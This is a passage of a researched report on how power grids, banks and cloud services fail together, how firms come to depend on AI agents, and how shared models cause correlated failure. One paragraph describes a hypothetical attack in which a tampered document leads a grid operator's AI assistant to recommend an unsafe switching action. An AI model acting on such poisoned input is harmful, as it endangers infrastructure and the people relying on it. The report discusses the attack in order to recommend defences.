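The EU's three financial supervisory authorities, the ESAs (2026), collect reports of major computer incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026), financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or about one for every five or six firms. Two thirds of the incidents caused clients little or no disruption, and around a third affected more than one country.

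ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* lists system failures and external events as the main causes of these incidents. Almost a third began with a failure at a third party. These third parties included financial firms as well as technology suppliers, so the share from outside finance must be smaller.

The share of computer incidents that involve another sector depends on the definition. It is a few per cent if the incident report has to name a second sector, and up to about a third in finance if the fault only has to begin at another organisation. Neither figure includes storms, floods or ordinary power cuts that nobody reported as computer incidents.

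These counts also give a ten-minute fault the same weight as a national blackout. *How hazard-related disruptions become system-wide crises* (Bahmani, 2026) compares 43 disasters between 1980 and 2025 in which the first failure led to others. The review includes only disasters that spread, so it can't show how often disasters do. It finds that severity depended less on the number of steps in the chain than on which critical functions failed, and that connected systems often had no fallback. The official accounts of four large failures show the same two factors, and how each failure spread from one system to another.

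### Gas and electricity in Texas, February 2021

Texas provides the clearest case of two networks that made each other fail. Gas fuels many of the power stations there, and gas producers need electricity to process and transport the gas, as Utility Dive explains in its account of the federal inquiry. During a severe winter storm in the week of 14 February 2021, the damage went round in a loop:

1. The cold stopped equipment at gas wells, processing plants and power stations.
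2. Gas-fired power stations could not get enough gas at high enough pressure, so more of them shut down.
3. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, ordered rolling blackouts to keep demand from exceeding supply.
4. Some of those blackouts cut off the electricity to gas producers, which reduced the gas supply further and led back to step 2.

*The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) is the official inquiry by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which oversees the reliability of North America's grids. It reports that an average of 34,000 MW of generation was out of service for more than two days, nearly half of the highest winter demand ERCOT had recorded.

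ERCOT cut demand by 20,000 MW, the largest cut operators had ever made manually in the United States. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*. The crisis ended as the weather warmed and power stations returned to service.

The storm started the crisis as a common cause that hit both the gas and power networks, and the loop between them made it worse. The Dallas television station NBC 5 reports that the inquiry ranked the fuel shortage as the second leading cause of the power outages. Power cuts helped shut down some gas wells, while the cold had stopped others directly.

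The rolling blackouts kept the grid from collapsing, so Texas avoided the sudden total loss that Buldyrev's model predicts, but they also caused the damage to the gas network at step 4. Parandehgheibi and colleagues saw the same problem in their simulations, where cuts in demand also hit communication nodes. The inquiry recommended doing more to keep the electricity on at gas facilities during forced outages, which removes one side of the loop without new power stations.

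Gas and electricity are both part of the energy sector, so even this loop did not connect two of the four sectors where AI agents might work. FERC's *Final report February 2021 freeze underscores winterization recommendations* quotes NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, calling for "substantially better coordination" between the two systems. If gas and electricity companies had not planned for their dependence on each other, companies in different sectors are unlikely to have done much better.

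### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

On 28 April 2025, all of continental Spain and Portugal lost power. The first generators disconnected at 12:32, and the cascade that followed lasted about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation, a publication for grid engineers. Spain had been using 25,638 MW and Portugal 5,900 MW.

A panel of 49 experts investigating for the European association of grid operators concluded that many factors combined, including oscillations, weak voltage control, sudden drops in output and generators that disconnected (ENTSO-E, 2026). Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the panel pointed to the system's inability to control excessive voltage.

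High voltage can spread a failure much as a shortage of power can. Generators disconnect when the voltage becomes too high for their equipment. If some of them had been holding the voltage down, it rises further and more generators disconnect. In Italy the voltage had collapsed rather than risen, but the generators' own protection also turned a disturbance into a blackout there.

The loss of power then affected the other sectors at different speeds. Electric trains and metros stopped at once, and many shops could accept only cash. Mobile phone networks failed over the afternoon as the batteries at their masts ran down. Hospitals and airports kept running on their own generators.

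This was a one-way cascade from electricity to transport, payments and communications. ENTSO-E lists only causes within the electricity system, and the grid had collapsed long before the phone networks' batteries ran out. Losing communications could therefore have harmed the grid only by slowing its restoration, as it did in Italy.

Operators rebuilt the grid using hydroelectric stations and power from France and Morocco. Restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. All four sectors considered here had stopped or worked badly for much of that time, and the loss of electricity was the only connection between their failures.

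### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 a single file disrupted several sectors without any failure having to spread from one to another. CrowdStrike sent the file to Falcon, its program that watches computers for signs of an attack. The file made Falcon read memory outside its permitted area. Because Falcon runs in the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls everything else, Windows crashed too.

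The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* lists unusually varied consequences: television stations went off the air, flights were disrupted and hospitals cancelled appointments. Airlines and hospitals normally have little to do with each other, and no map of dependency links between their sectors would have revealed the danger.

TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that the outage affected 8.5 million devices, under 1% of all Windows machines. These losses were far from random, because CrowdStrike's customers include many large organisations that run essential services. One company could also lose thousands of machines at once, including those it would have used as spares. A percolation model that removes 1% of nodes at random would therefore understate the damage, since a well-connected network barely changes after such a loss.

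CrowdStrike's faulty file was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Withdrawing it protected the computers that had not yet loaded it. Many of the others kept restarting and crashing before they could download a correction, so staff had to repair them one by one.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that by the evening of 29 July, the number of Windows machines running Falcon that were online was back to about 99% of its level before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was essentially complete after ten days. Many organisations had their main services back much sooner.

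### The Amazon outage of October 2025

The failure at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, combined a cascade with a common cause. It began at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October, in a group of data centres in northern Virginia, when a fault occurred in the automated system that manages the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. InfoQ (2025) describes the fault as a race condition, meaning the result depended on which of several automated processes finished first. They had long finished in a harmless order, but this time the order was different and other programs could no longer find DynamoDB's address.

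Several of Amazon's other services rely on DynamoDB, so they failed too. Customers could not start new virtual servers, for example, or run some kinds of program on demand. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, DynamoDB had higher error rates than usual until 2:40 a.m. From 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m., customers had trouble with the equipment that distributes traffic among servers. The whole disruption ended at 2:20 p.m.

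DynamoDB was impaired for just under three hours, but the wider disruption lasted 14.5 hours. About 80% of the disruption came after Amazon had fixed the original fault, because dependent services took longer to recover. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), which draws on measurements from outside Amazon, puts the total at more than 15 hours. It lists the messaging services Slack and Snapchat and the software company Atlassian among those affected. Customers of several British banks, including Lloyds, also lost online access to their accounts.

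Whether the Amazon failure counts as a cascade or a common-cause failure depends on which systems one compares. Inside Amazon, the failure cascaded in one direction, from the address system to DynamoDB and then to the services that use it. A bank and a messaging service that both rented servers from Amazon failed through a common cause, since neither depended on the other.

### A week of outages in November 2026

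Failures that happen close together may be unrelated. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists failures in the United States and beyond between 11 and 17 November 2026. The table leaves out a brief sign-in problem at the hotel company Marriott.

| Date | Organisation | What happened | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace services failed worldwide | A hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
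| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights stayed on the ground nationwide for over four hours | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments ran late | A software bug that affected its hardware |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Departures ran late | A system outage |
| 17 November | Apple | The App Store and other services failed | An internal update |
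| 17 November | National Security Agency | A classified internal network went down | Maintenance |

Communications, transport and finance all had disruptions at around the same time, but the government and the companies, including Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, said they had no evidence that the disruptions were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft added that neither AI nor agents had caused its outage.

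Serious computer failures are also common enough for some to coincide by chance. The ESAs' figure for 2025 works out at 65 major incidents a week in EU finance alone. Few of those were as large as the November outages, so this rate can't rule out a link, but several failures in the same week are weak evidence of one.

AI may have contributed indirectly. AI tools are finding many security flaws in widely used software, and organisations are hurrying to fix them before attackers use them. Hasty fixes can themselves cause failures. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said this had happened at the National Security Agency. He said agencies had installed fixes after an October alert about flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and some systems did "not come back up".

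If a single alert led many organisations to install the same faulty repair at once, they would fail through a common cause, much as they did with CrowdStrike. Only one of the November outages in the table has an official explanation of this kind. Testing the idea further would require knowing which repairs each organisation had installed and when.

### How long joint failures last

Most joint failures last hours or days, and in well-documented cases the original fault usually lasts for only a small part of that time.

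| Event | How the failure crossed between systems | Original fault | Time until recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2021 | Two-way cascade between gas and electricity, after a common cause | Severe cold for several days | Up to four days |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Common cause | 78 minutes | About ten days for nearly all machines |
| Iberia, 2025 | One-way cascade from electricity | About 90 seconds | 12 to 16 hours |
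| Amazon, 2025 | Common cause between customers, one-way cascade inside Amazon | Just under three hours | About 14.5 hours |

How people carry out repairs explains much of the difference. A grid operator can reconnect a whole city by closing a few switches, if there is power to send. Amazon could correct its address records in one place, without customers having to visit their servers. CrowdStrike also needed only one correction, but staff had to get it onto millions of separate machines, so a joint failure with a trivial cause can last longer than a national blackout.

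This section includes these four events because they were large and well documented, so they can't show which form of joint failure is most common. The best evidence on that is still the news database, in which one-way cascades from energy and telecommunications dominate. No comparable count covers the years since 2009. The recent events suggest that shared software has become a second major route, though its share of all joint failures is unknown.

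Sectors have therefore failed together before, contrary to the premise that they used to fail separately. In Iberia, energy, communications, transport and payments all failed on one afternoon, and the causes investigators found did not involve AI agents. The historical evidence includes no well-documented case in which two of these sectors kept making each other fail until both collapsed. Texas came closest, but there the feedback was between two parts of the energy sector, and operators could still cut demand to keep the grid from collapsing.

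## When operations come to depend on AI agents

In Texas, gas producers shut down because their equipment had no backup source of electricity. A company can come to depend on an AI agent in the same way, even if it did the same work without one a few years ago. In late 2026, agents in finance mostly advise people or carry out routine actions, while electricity companies use AI mainly to forecast and plan. Nothing so far shows that either sector would stop without these systems, but many banks have hardly tested what would happen if they lost them.

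### How an aid becomes a dependency

Suppose a bank gets 10,000 alerts a day about suspicious payments, and 50 employees check 200 each. The bank brings in an AI agent to do the first check. For some months the employees still check every alert themselves, so a failure of the agent would disrupt almost nothing. Then the bank moves 45 of them to other jobs and keeps five for difficult cases. If the agent now fails, those five can check only 1,000 alerts a day, and 90% go unchecked.

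The effects also outlast the failure. After one day without the agent, 9,000 alerts are waiting. If the agent can check 12,000 a day when it returns, and 10,000 new ones arrive each day, it can check only 2,000 old alerts a day, so clearing the backlog takes four and a half days.

The American Banker opinion article *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly* describes this process in real banks. AI systems filter and score large volumes of work before staff see any of it, and banks have cut back the manual and rule-based methods that used to do this. Their continuity plans still list manual reviews, but the article questions whether banks have enough people with the right skills to do them at scale.

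The agent in the example has no power to block a payment or close an account, but the bank can't do without it. How much an agent may decide is therefore separate from how badly a company needs it. If traders can take over its positions, an agent that trades on its own could be easier to replace than one that only sorts a queue.

If the nodes are a company's operations and the other network is its AI service, the coupling fraction, q, should count only the operations that would stop without the service. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 operations use agents, and staff or older software could keep 45 of those going. Only 15 would stop, so q is 0.15 rather than 0.6. Each working fallback lowers q, and in the partly coupled networks described earlier, a lower q makes the sudden drop smaller.

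The fraction also depends on how long the failure lasts. The table shows three operations at an imaginary bank.

| Operation | Without the agent | One-hour failure | Three-day failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | Programmers work more slowly | Continues | Continues |
| Deciding loan applications | Applications wait | No harm done | Stops |
| Screening payments for fraud | Too few people to check them | Stops | Stops |

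For these three operations, q is a third after an hour and two thirds after three days. A fallback that lasts an afternoon may therefore be enough for one kind of failure but not for another.

### What agents do in finance

The most detailed figures on agents in finance come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (October 2026), its survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms behave. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 105 firms answered the detailed questions about agents. Of these, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. A firm can appear in several rows of the table.

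| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Act, but need a person's approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms. The most common agents help staff with office work or write code, and 16% of firms use agents to communicate with customers automatically. No more than 9% use agents, or plan to in the coming year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

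*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Financial Times* reporting, names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that do not let AI decide trades by itself. Software may still place many of their orders. Trading algorithms were buying and selling within fractions of a second long before language models existed, and Collins (2026) notes in *AI Infrastructure and Data Centre Risks for Canadian Financial Institutions* that they increasingly use machine learning to choose and execute trades. A market could therefore depend heavily on automation but very little on AI agents.

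Another survey seems to contradict the British one. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, CIO Dive reports. So 58% of all firms had autonomous agents, against 2% in Britain. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of autonomy, since 46% of the British firms have agents that act within preset rules, which some people would call autonomous.

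AI agents are gaining authority. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, published in 2026, describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. In November the FCA published guidance for companies wanting to offer agents in financial services. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or invest at speed and scale.

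Human approval offers less protection than it seems to. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that people who approve an AI system's suggestions may come to do so without using their own judgement. Someone who approves 500 suggestions a day may also be unable to do the underlying work if the agent stops.

Regulators have found AI being used or tested in important operations. APRA (2026), the Australian regulator of banks, insurers and pension funds, examined a group of the largest in late 2025 and found many trialling or introducing AI to sort insurance claims, process loan applications and disrupt fraud. In Canada, Collins finds AI used in credit scoring, claims processing and monitoring for money laundering. These findings cover AI in general, including older statistical models, so they don't show how much of the work agents do.

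If such a system fails, claims and loan applications can usually wait a day. Fraud checks are more urgent, because without them the bank must either let payments through unchecked or hold them back. According to American Banker's article, fraud losses would likely rise if the checks stall. Holding payments back would avoid those losses, but it would spread the failure beyond the bank by delaying customers' payments.

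### What AI does in the electricity supply

Electricity grids have used automatic control for decades. Relays disconnect overloaded equipment, generators adjust their output when the frequency changes, and control-room software sends generators new targets every few seconds. These controls follow fixed rules and equations and don't require a language model.

The newer uses mostly involve preparation. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that electricity companies use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. Results are uneven and nobody can audit the outputs, which limits wider use. One expert told Wilden that most of these companies could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

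Several grid operators use AI to study new connections. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* describes such work at PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, and at the power company Duke Energy. Walton's *Machine Learning Curves* (2026) reports that ERCOT, the Texas operator, is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for the same purpose. If these tools failed, new power stations and data centres would wait longer for a connection, but the existing grid would keep running.

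Dispatch, the decision about which power stations run and at what output, is closer to live operation. *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026) reports savings of $20 million from better dispatch and up to $100,000 an hour from better forecasts at two American power companies. Companies used computers to calculate dispatch long before agents existed, and the savings alone don't show whether the new tools are agents or improved versions of the old ones.

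If a company could return to its previous forecasting method, losing the AI would cost it about as much as the AI had been saving, at most $100,000 an hour. It would run more expensive power stations than necessary, but customers would still have electricity. The cost would be much higher if the company had retired the older method.

AI may soon be used in grid control rooms. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy is funding tools to support grid operators in real time. Funding a tool comes before relying on it, and operators would still do the switching themselves.

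Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical case of this kind in *SoK*. A grid operator uses an AI assistant that reads manuals, fault reports and notes about the network. An attacker tampers with one of those documents, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks routine. A tired operator under time pressure accepts it, and the stress on neighbouring systems grows. Because the assistant is still running, a fallback for outages would not help unless somebody noticed the error and switched the assistant off.

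To limit such harm, Thapa and colleagues recommend restricting what an AI system can reach and do, requiring human approval for some actions, and keeping a way to undo them. These limits also make it easier to keep a fallback, because people continue to do part of the work.

### Logistics and communications

There is much less evidence for logistics and communications. Thapa and colleagues list transport and communications among the sectors that increasingly use advanced AI, but their introduction gives no count of deployments. The British, Australian and Canadian findings on AI use all concern financial firms, and there is no good reason to assume that freight companies or telephone networks give their agents the same authority as banks do.

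Both sectors also have a lot of older automation. Routers follow fixed rules to send data around a broken cable, usually without a human decision. Warehouses have sorting machines, and delivery companies have long planned their routes by computer. Answers to a survey question about just "AI" would mix these systems with language-model agents.

The consequences of a failure would depend on the task. If an agent that helps engineers diagnose faults in a phone network goes down, the network keeps carrying calls, but the next repair takes longer. If an agent that assigns lorries to loading bays goes down, the depot may have to stop within the hour unless a dispatcher can take over. Deliveries of perishable food and hospital supplies can wait less time than deliveries of furniture. An assessor would therefore need to know whether each operation uses an agent and how many hours it can wait.

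### Lost skills and untested fallbacks

A written procedure is only a fallback if people can still follow it. Italian grid staff could work the switches by hand in 2003 because they had manual controls and knew how to use them. A bank that replaces its fraud team with AI agents loses the staff and, after a few years, the knowledge needed to check for fraud without the agents.

It is hard to say how far this has gone. American Banker's article raises a doubt about skills but does not measure them, and Collins writes that failures of cloud services increasingly threaten functions that banks cannot easily perform by hand. Neither reports an experiment in which staff tried to do an agent's work. Most agents are recent, so many of the people who used to do the work are probably still employed. The risk should grow as they leave.

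There is better evidence on testing. The consultancy KPMG (2026) asked 150 British banking executives about AI failures:

| Answer | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| AI is vital or very important to core operations | 75% |
| The bank could keep operating in a large AI disruption | 93% |
| The bank has run only one test of a failure of its AI systems | 47% |
| The bank has run no such test | 26% |

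The second and fourth rows add up to 119%, so at least 19% of the executives were confident even though their bank had never tried it. KPMG sells advice on such risks, so it has a reason to stress them, but the low number of tests fits what APRA found in Australia, where few of the large institutions it examined had tested how they would leave or replace a critical AI provider. APRA expects a credible fallback wherever AI supports a critical operation.

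Instead of falling back on manual work, a bank could switch to another company's model or return to its old rule-based software. These fallbacks also require practice, because a different model may respond differently to the same instructions, and the old software may no longer connect to the bank's current systems.

Banks also need a fallback so they can switch off an agent that misbehaves. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* quotes Sumeet Chabria, a former Bank of America technology executive, who wants a rehearsed plan that specifies who may stop the system, what triggers the decision and what takes over. If nothing can take over, stopping a faulty agent causes the outage the bank wants to avoid, which gives managers a reason to leave it running.

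The headline figure comes from a survey of 230 banking professionals by the information company Wolters Kluwer. According to CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents*, 72% of them named either kill switches or the reporting of AI failures to regulators as the area where they were least prepared. The result is a sign of unease, but it doesn't establish that 72% of banks have no way to stop a model, because a bank can still have some measures in place in the area where it is least prepared.

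### What a power failure does to AI agents

Agents also depend on the other sectors. Most run in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and network connections. Collins cites estimates that the average power use of a rack of servers has risen from 8 to 17 kilowatts in two years and could reach 30 by 2027. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so a rack now gives off about as much as eight or nine electric room heaters. Backup power supplies therefore have to run the cooling as well as the servers.

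If agents need the grid and the grid comes to need agents, a failure could pass back and forth as it does in Buldyrev's model. A regional power cut would run roughly as follows:

1. The grid supply stops, and batteries keep the data centre running until its diesel generators start.
2. The generators power the servers and the cooling for as long as the fuel lasts.
3. Offices, depots and mobile phone masts in the region lose power too. Their users may be unable to reach an agent that is still running.
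4. If the fuel runs out first, the data centre shuts down. Its agents stop for customers elsewhere as well, including those who still have electricity, unless the provider can move the work to another region.
5. The loop closes only if losing the agents cuts off more of the grid or delays its repair.

Collins writes that backup generators can last for hours, but not for the days or weeks of a major grid failure. In the blackouts described earlier, whether a data centre kept running would have depended on how much fuel it had. With 12 hours of fuel, it would have lasted until Portugal finished restoring power in 2025, but would have run out four hours before Spain finished. Some sites would have needed less, since power returned to different areas at different times. Two days of fuel would have been enough anywhere in the Iberian blackout, but not in the longest Texas outages, which lasted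 four days.

Some data centre companies are building their own gas-fired power stations. Collins points out that bad weather can disrupt the gas supply too. In the Texas storm, a data centre with its own gas plant could have lost its main power supply and its alternative at the same time.

The third step may matter most in practice. A warehouse in Iberia that relied on an agent in a distant data centre would have lost it when the mobile networks failed, even if the data centre had fuel for a week. The warehouse's own lights and machines would usually have stopped earlier, so losing the agent would add little damage. The loss would matter more at a site that has a generator but only a mobile connection to the agent.

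On present evidence, the fifth step does not happen, because AI agents depend on the electricity supply but it does not depend on them. Relays and generators respond to the grid without input from a data centre, and the AI tools in use mostly forecast or plan. A grid operator could manage without them for a day, though it would pay more for electricity.

Data centres also strain the grid by using so much electricity. Collins cites forecasts that they could use up to 12% of American electricity by 2028 and warns that this could cause blackouts in severe weather. But this does not form the loop in Buldyrev's model, because a data centre that switches to its own generators when power is short takes load off the grid and eases the shortage. The same switch could do harm when voltage is already too high, as it was in Iberia, because losing a large load tends to push voltage higher.

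Repairs offer a more plausible route to a two-way dependence. Diesel generators need fuel deliveries, which a fuel company might use agents to plan. If those agents ran in the data centre that was waiting for the diesel, the company would need the data centre to plan the delivery, and the data centre would need the delivery to recover. Using agents to dispatch repair crews could create a similar problem. These cases are hypothetical, but a company could check for them by listing where its agents run, and could keep a telephone number that works without them.

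### How much of each sector would stop

None of these surveys measures q. They count firms that use agents, but measuring q would require knowing what share of operations stop without them. The British survey counts a firm with one experimental agent the same as a bank that uses agents throughout.

| Sector | What the evidence shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Agents are common, and few have broad authority; many banks have run one outage test or none | How much fraud screening, lending and claims work would stop |
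| Energy | AI forecasts, plans and helps with dispatch; real-time support for operators is at the funding stage | Whether companies have kept their older methods |
| Logistics | Advanced AI is in use in transport, with no count of agents | What agents decide, and how long depots could work without them |
| Communications | Advanced AI is in use, with no count of agents | Whether any network needs an agent to keep carrying traffic |

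Energy probably has the lowest q for failures of a few hours, because automatic control of the grid predates agents and works without them. Agents in finance have little authority, which lowers the risk of unwanted trades and payments. But this is only weak evidence that finance does not depend on them, because work can still stop when a system that only sorts alerts fails. A New York audit found risk in electricity companies' "growing dependency" on AI, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

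Companies could measure the fraction themselves. APRA expects each institution to keep an inventory of its uses of AI, which could be used to choose the operations to test. Companies could switch off the agent in each operation for an hour, and later for a day, to see how much of the normal work the remaining staff and software could do. The hour-long test alone would miss problems with loan applications that can wait a day but not a week.

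## Shared models and cloud services as a common cause of failure

Companies that never do business with each other can stop at the same time because they use the same AI model, the same cloud region (a group of a provider's data centres in one area) or the same software library (ready-made code that many programs include). Distance doesn't protect them the way short dependency lengths protected the lattices, because a depot in Rotterdam and a bank in Toronto can use the same region. A company that switches off its own agents for an hour learns how much it needs them, but not whether a bank, a port and a phone company would all lose theirs at once.

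Failures in shared software have already disrupted companies in many sectors on the same day. AI models are another shared component, since a small number of them support work in many sectors. In tests, models from different developers often make the same mistakes. There is still no good estimate of how much of finance, energy, logistics and communications would stop if one model failed.

### Outages, updates, vulnerabilities and errors of judgement

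In an outage, the shared service stops or nobody can reach it, as when Amazon's cloud failed in October 2025. An outage can also happen when nothing is broken. The European Systemic Risk Board monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) reports that Anthropic, citing US export controls, suspended all customers' access to its latest models with strong hacking abilities, which customers had been using in a limited programme to find security flaws. If a government restricted a model that companies used for daily work, every customer could lose it at once.

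CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 crashed computers, but a model provider could cause similar trouble with an update that doesn't crash any. Suppose a new version of a model writes the month before the day, while the software at a bank and a depot expects the day first. Payments and deliveries would both go out on the wrong dates.

A shared vulnerability is a security flaw in something that many companies use. It may do no harm for years, but once attackers find it, they can use it against one company or against all of them at the same time.

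In a shared error of judgement, the model runs normally but gives the same wrong answer to everyone who asks a similar question. Suppose agents built on the same model accept a false report that a port has closed. A bank's agent might then refuse credit to the port's customers while a freight company's agent sends its ships elsewhere.

| Type of failure | When companies notice | Whether a second model helps |
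|---|---|---|
| Outage | Within minutes | Yes, unless both models run in the same cloud region |
| Faulty update | Usually within hours | Yes, and so does returning to the old version |
| Shared vulnerability | When an attacker uses it or a researcher finds it | Not if the flaw is in a library that both models need |
| Shared error of judgement | Possibly never, since nothing has stopped | Only if the second model makes different mistakes |

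### How a little sharing changes the odds

Reliability engineers use a simple measure, the beta factor, to calculate the effect of a shared component on backup equipment. For a pair of backup pumps, it is the share of each pump's failures that come from a common cause, such as seals from the same bad batch.

Suppose finance, energy, logistics and communications each have a 1% chance of a serious nationwide failure in any given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail in the same year is 0.01⁴, or 10⁻⁸, equivalent to once in 100 million years.

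Now suppose that a tenth of each sector's failures come from one shared component whose failure stops all four. That component fails with a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year. All four sectors therefore fail together about once in 1,000 years, which is 100,000 times as often as if they failed independently, even though each sector's failure rate is unchanged.

| Share of failures from the common component | All four fail in the same year |
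|---|---|
| None | Once in 100 million years |
| 0.1% | Once in 100,000 years |
| 1% | Once in 10,000 years |
| 10% | Once in 1,000 years |

Almost all of the joint risk comes from the shared component, even when it causes only one failure in a thousand. Better equipment inside each sector therefore does little to reduce that risk. If engineers halved all the other failures, the last row of the table would stay the same.

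*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents. If each agent runs its own model, a fault affects only one agent and matters less as the number of agents grows, but a fault in a model they all run reaches every agent, however many there are. Backup copies, monitoring and the ability to undo actions reduce only the risk specific to each agent. The paper's numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real market.

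Among other simplifications, the four-sector example assumes that a failure of the component always stops every sector. If each sector had its own fallback that worked half the time, all four fallbacks would fail together only once in 16 attempts, so the joint failure would occur once in 16,000 years. But fallbacks can also share a common cause of failure. If all four sectors relied on the same fallback, the joint failure would occur once in 2,000 years.

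The example also assumes that the sectors are otherwise independent, which has never been true. The Iberian blackout stopped trains, payments and phones without any shared software, so the true risk before the sectors shared a component was far above 10⁻⁸. But counting by the year overstates the danger of independent failures, since four failures in one year may be months apart. If each failure lasts a day, the chance that four independent ones fall on the same date is only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ a year, whereas the failure of a shared component stops all four sectors at the same moment.

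The calculation also counts an hour's outage the same as four days without power, and the 10% figure is invented. Real sectors share many components in different combinations. For example, finance and communications might use one cloud provider while energy and logistics use another.

### Why past failures are a poor guide

Failure records from before the four sectors shared a component describe a system that no longer exists. An analyst who multiplied the sectors' recorded failure rates would get 10⁻⁸ both before and after the component was introduced, because each sector's own rate has not changed. The causes of the failures have changed, but a count of failures does not include causes.

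Waiting for new evidence doesn't help much either. If all four sectors fail together once in 1,000 years on average, there is a 95% chance of seeing no such failure in 50 years. That record would be almost as likely with the shared component as without it. An observer would need about 3,000 years for a 95% chance of seeing such a failure.

Smaller incidents are more useful than large ones for estimating risk because there are more of them. The CrowdStrike and Amazon failures showed which companies used the same software and how long repairs took, although neither stopped a whole sector. Such incidents are a reasonable basis for estimating the risk of a larger failure with the same causes. The estimate would miss types of failure that have not happened yet, such as a widespread error of judgement by a popular model.

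### How few companies supply models and cloud services

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, support AI applications in health care, finance, education and other fields. Of the notable models released in 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China. These figures don't show how many companies use each model.

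Figures for actual use are rougher. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report by the ESRB's scientific committee, cites an estimate that ChatGPT has more than 60% of subscriptions to generative AI systems. Many of those subscribers may be individuals, so the figure is only weak evidence of which models companies build into their operations.

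Cecchetti and colleagues also point out that software markets were concentrated before AI. About 90% of personal computers run an operating system from Microsoft or Apple, and the four largest suppliers of financial risk management systems have more than half of that market. Even without AI, banks that bought the same risk software could make the same mistake at the same time.

A company may not know which model it depends on. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a developer trains a model, one or more other companies adapt it, and the user sees only the finished product. Suppliers may keep the model's weaknesses confidential or not know about them. Some risks arise only from how several suppliers' products work together. A bank that buys a fraud checker and a freight company that buys a scheduling tool could therefore rely on the same model without either having chosen it.

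A provider can run copies of one model in several regions, so users who share a model don't always share a data centre. The copies protect against a fire or a power cut in one place, but not against a bad update or a flaw in the model itself, since every copy has it.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Evidence so far suggests that models from different developers often make the same mistakes, so adding a second developer's model may not be a good safeguard.

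*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, which come from three different developers, on 568 questions. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.77 across the three pairs, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together perfectly and 0 would mean no relationship. The average was 0.78 on the 414 questions that remained after excluding those whose answers the models might have seen in training.

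At that correlation, averaging three equally good forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15%. With uncorrelated errors, it would fall by 67%. The paper gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, and at 0.2 averaging would reduce the variance by 53%. But the human figures come from earlier research, so the people and the models answered different questions. Some events surprise nearly everyone, and a set with many questions about such events makes the errors of any group of forecasters more correlated.

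*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found similar limits to voting among models. When several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Models may choose the same wrong answer simply because it is tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a method that allows for this. Each model answers hard science questions from the GPQA-Diamond test, five times per question, so any two models produce 25 pairs of answers to each question. The researchers count the pairs in which both answers are wrong and identical. They compare that count with the number expected from the two models' error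 rates and from how often other models' wrong answers to that question coincide. The paper reports that a measure of how differently models seem to produce their text predicts how often they fail together.

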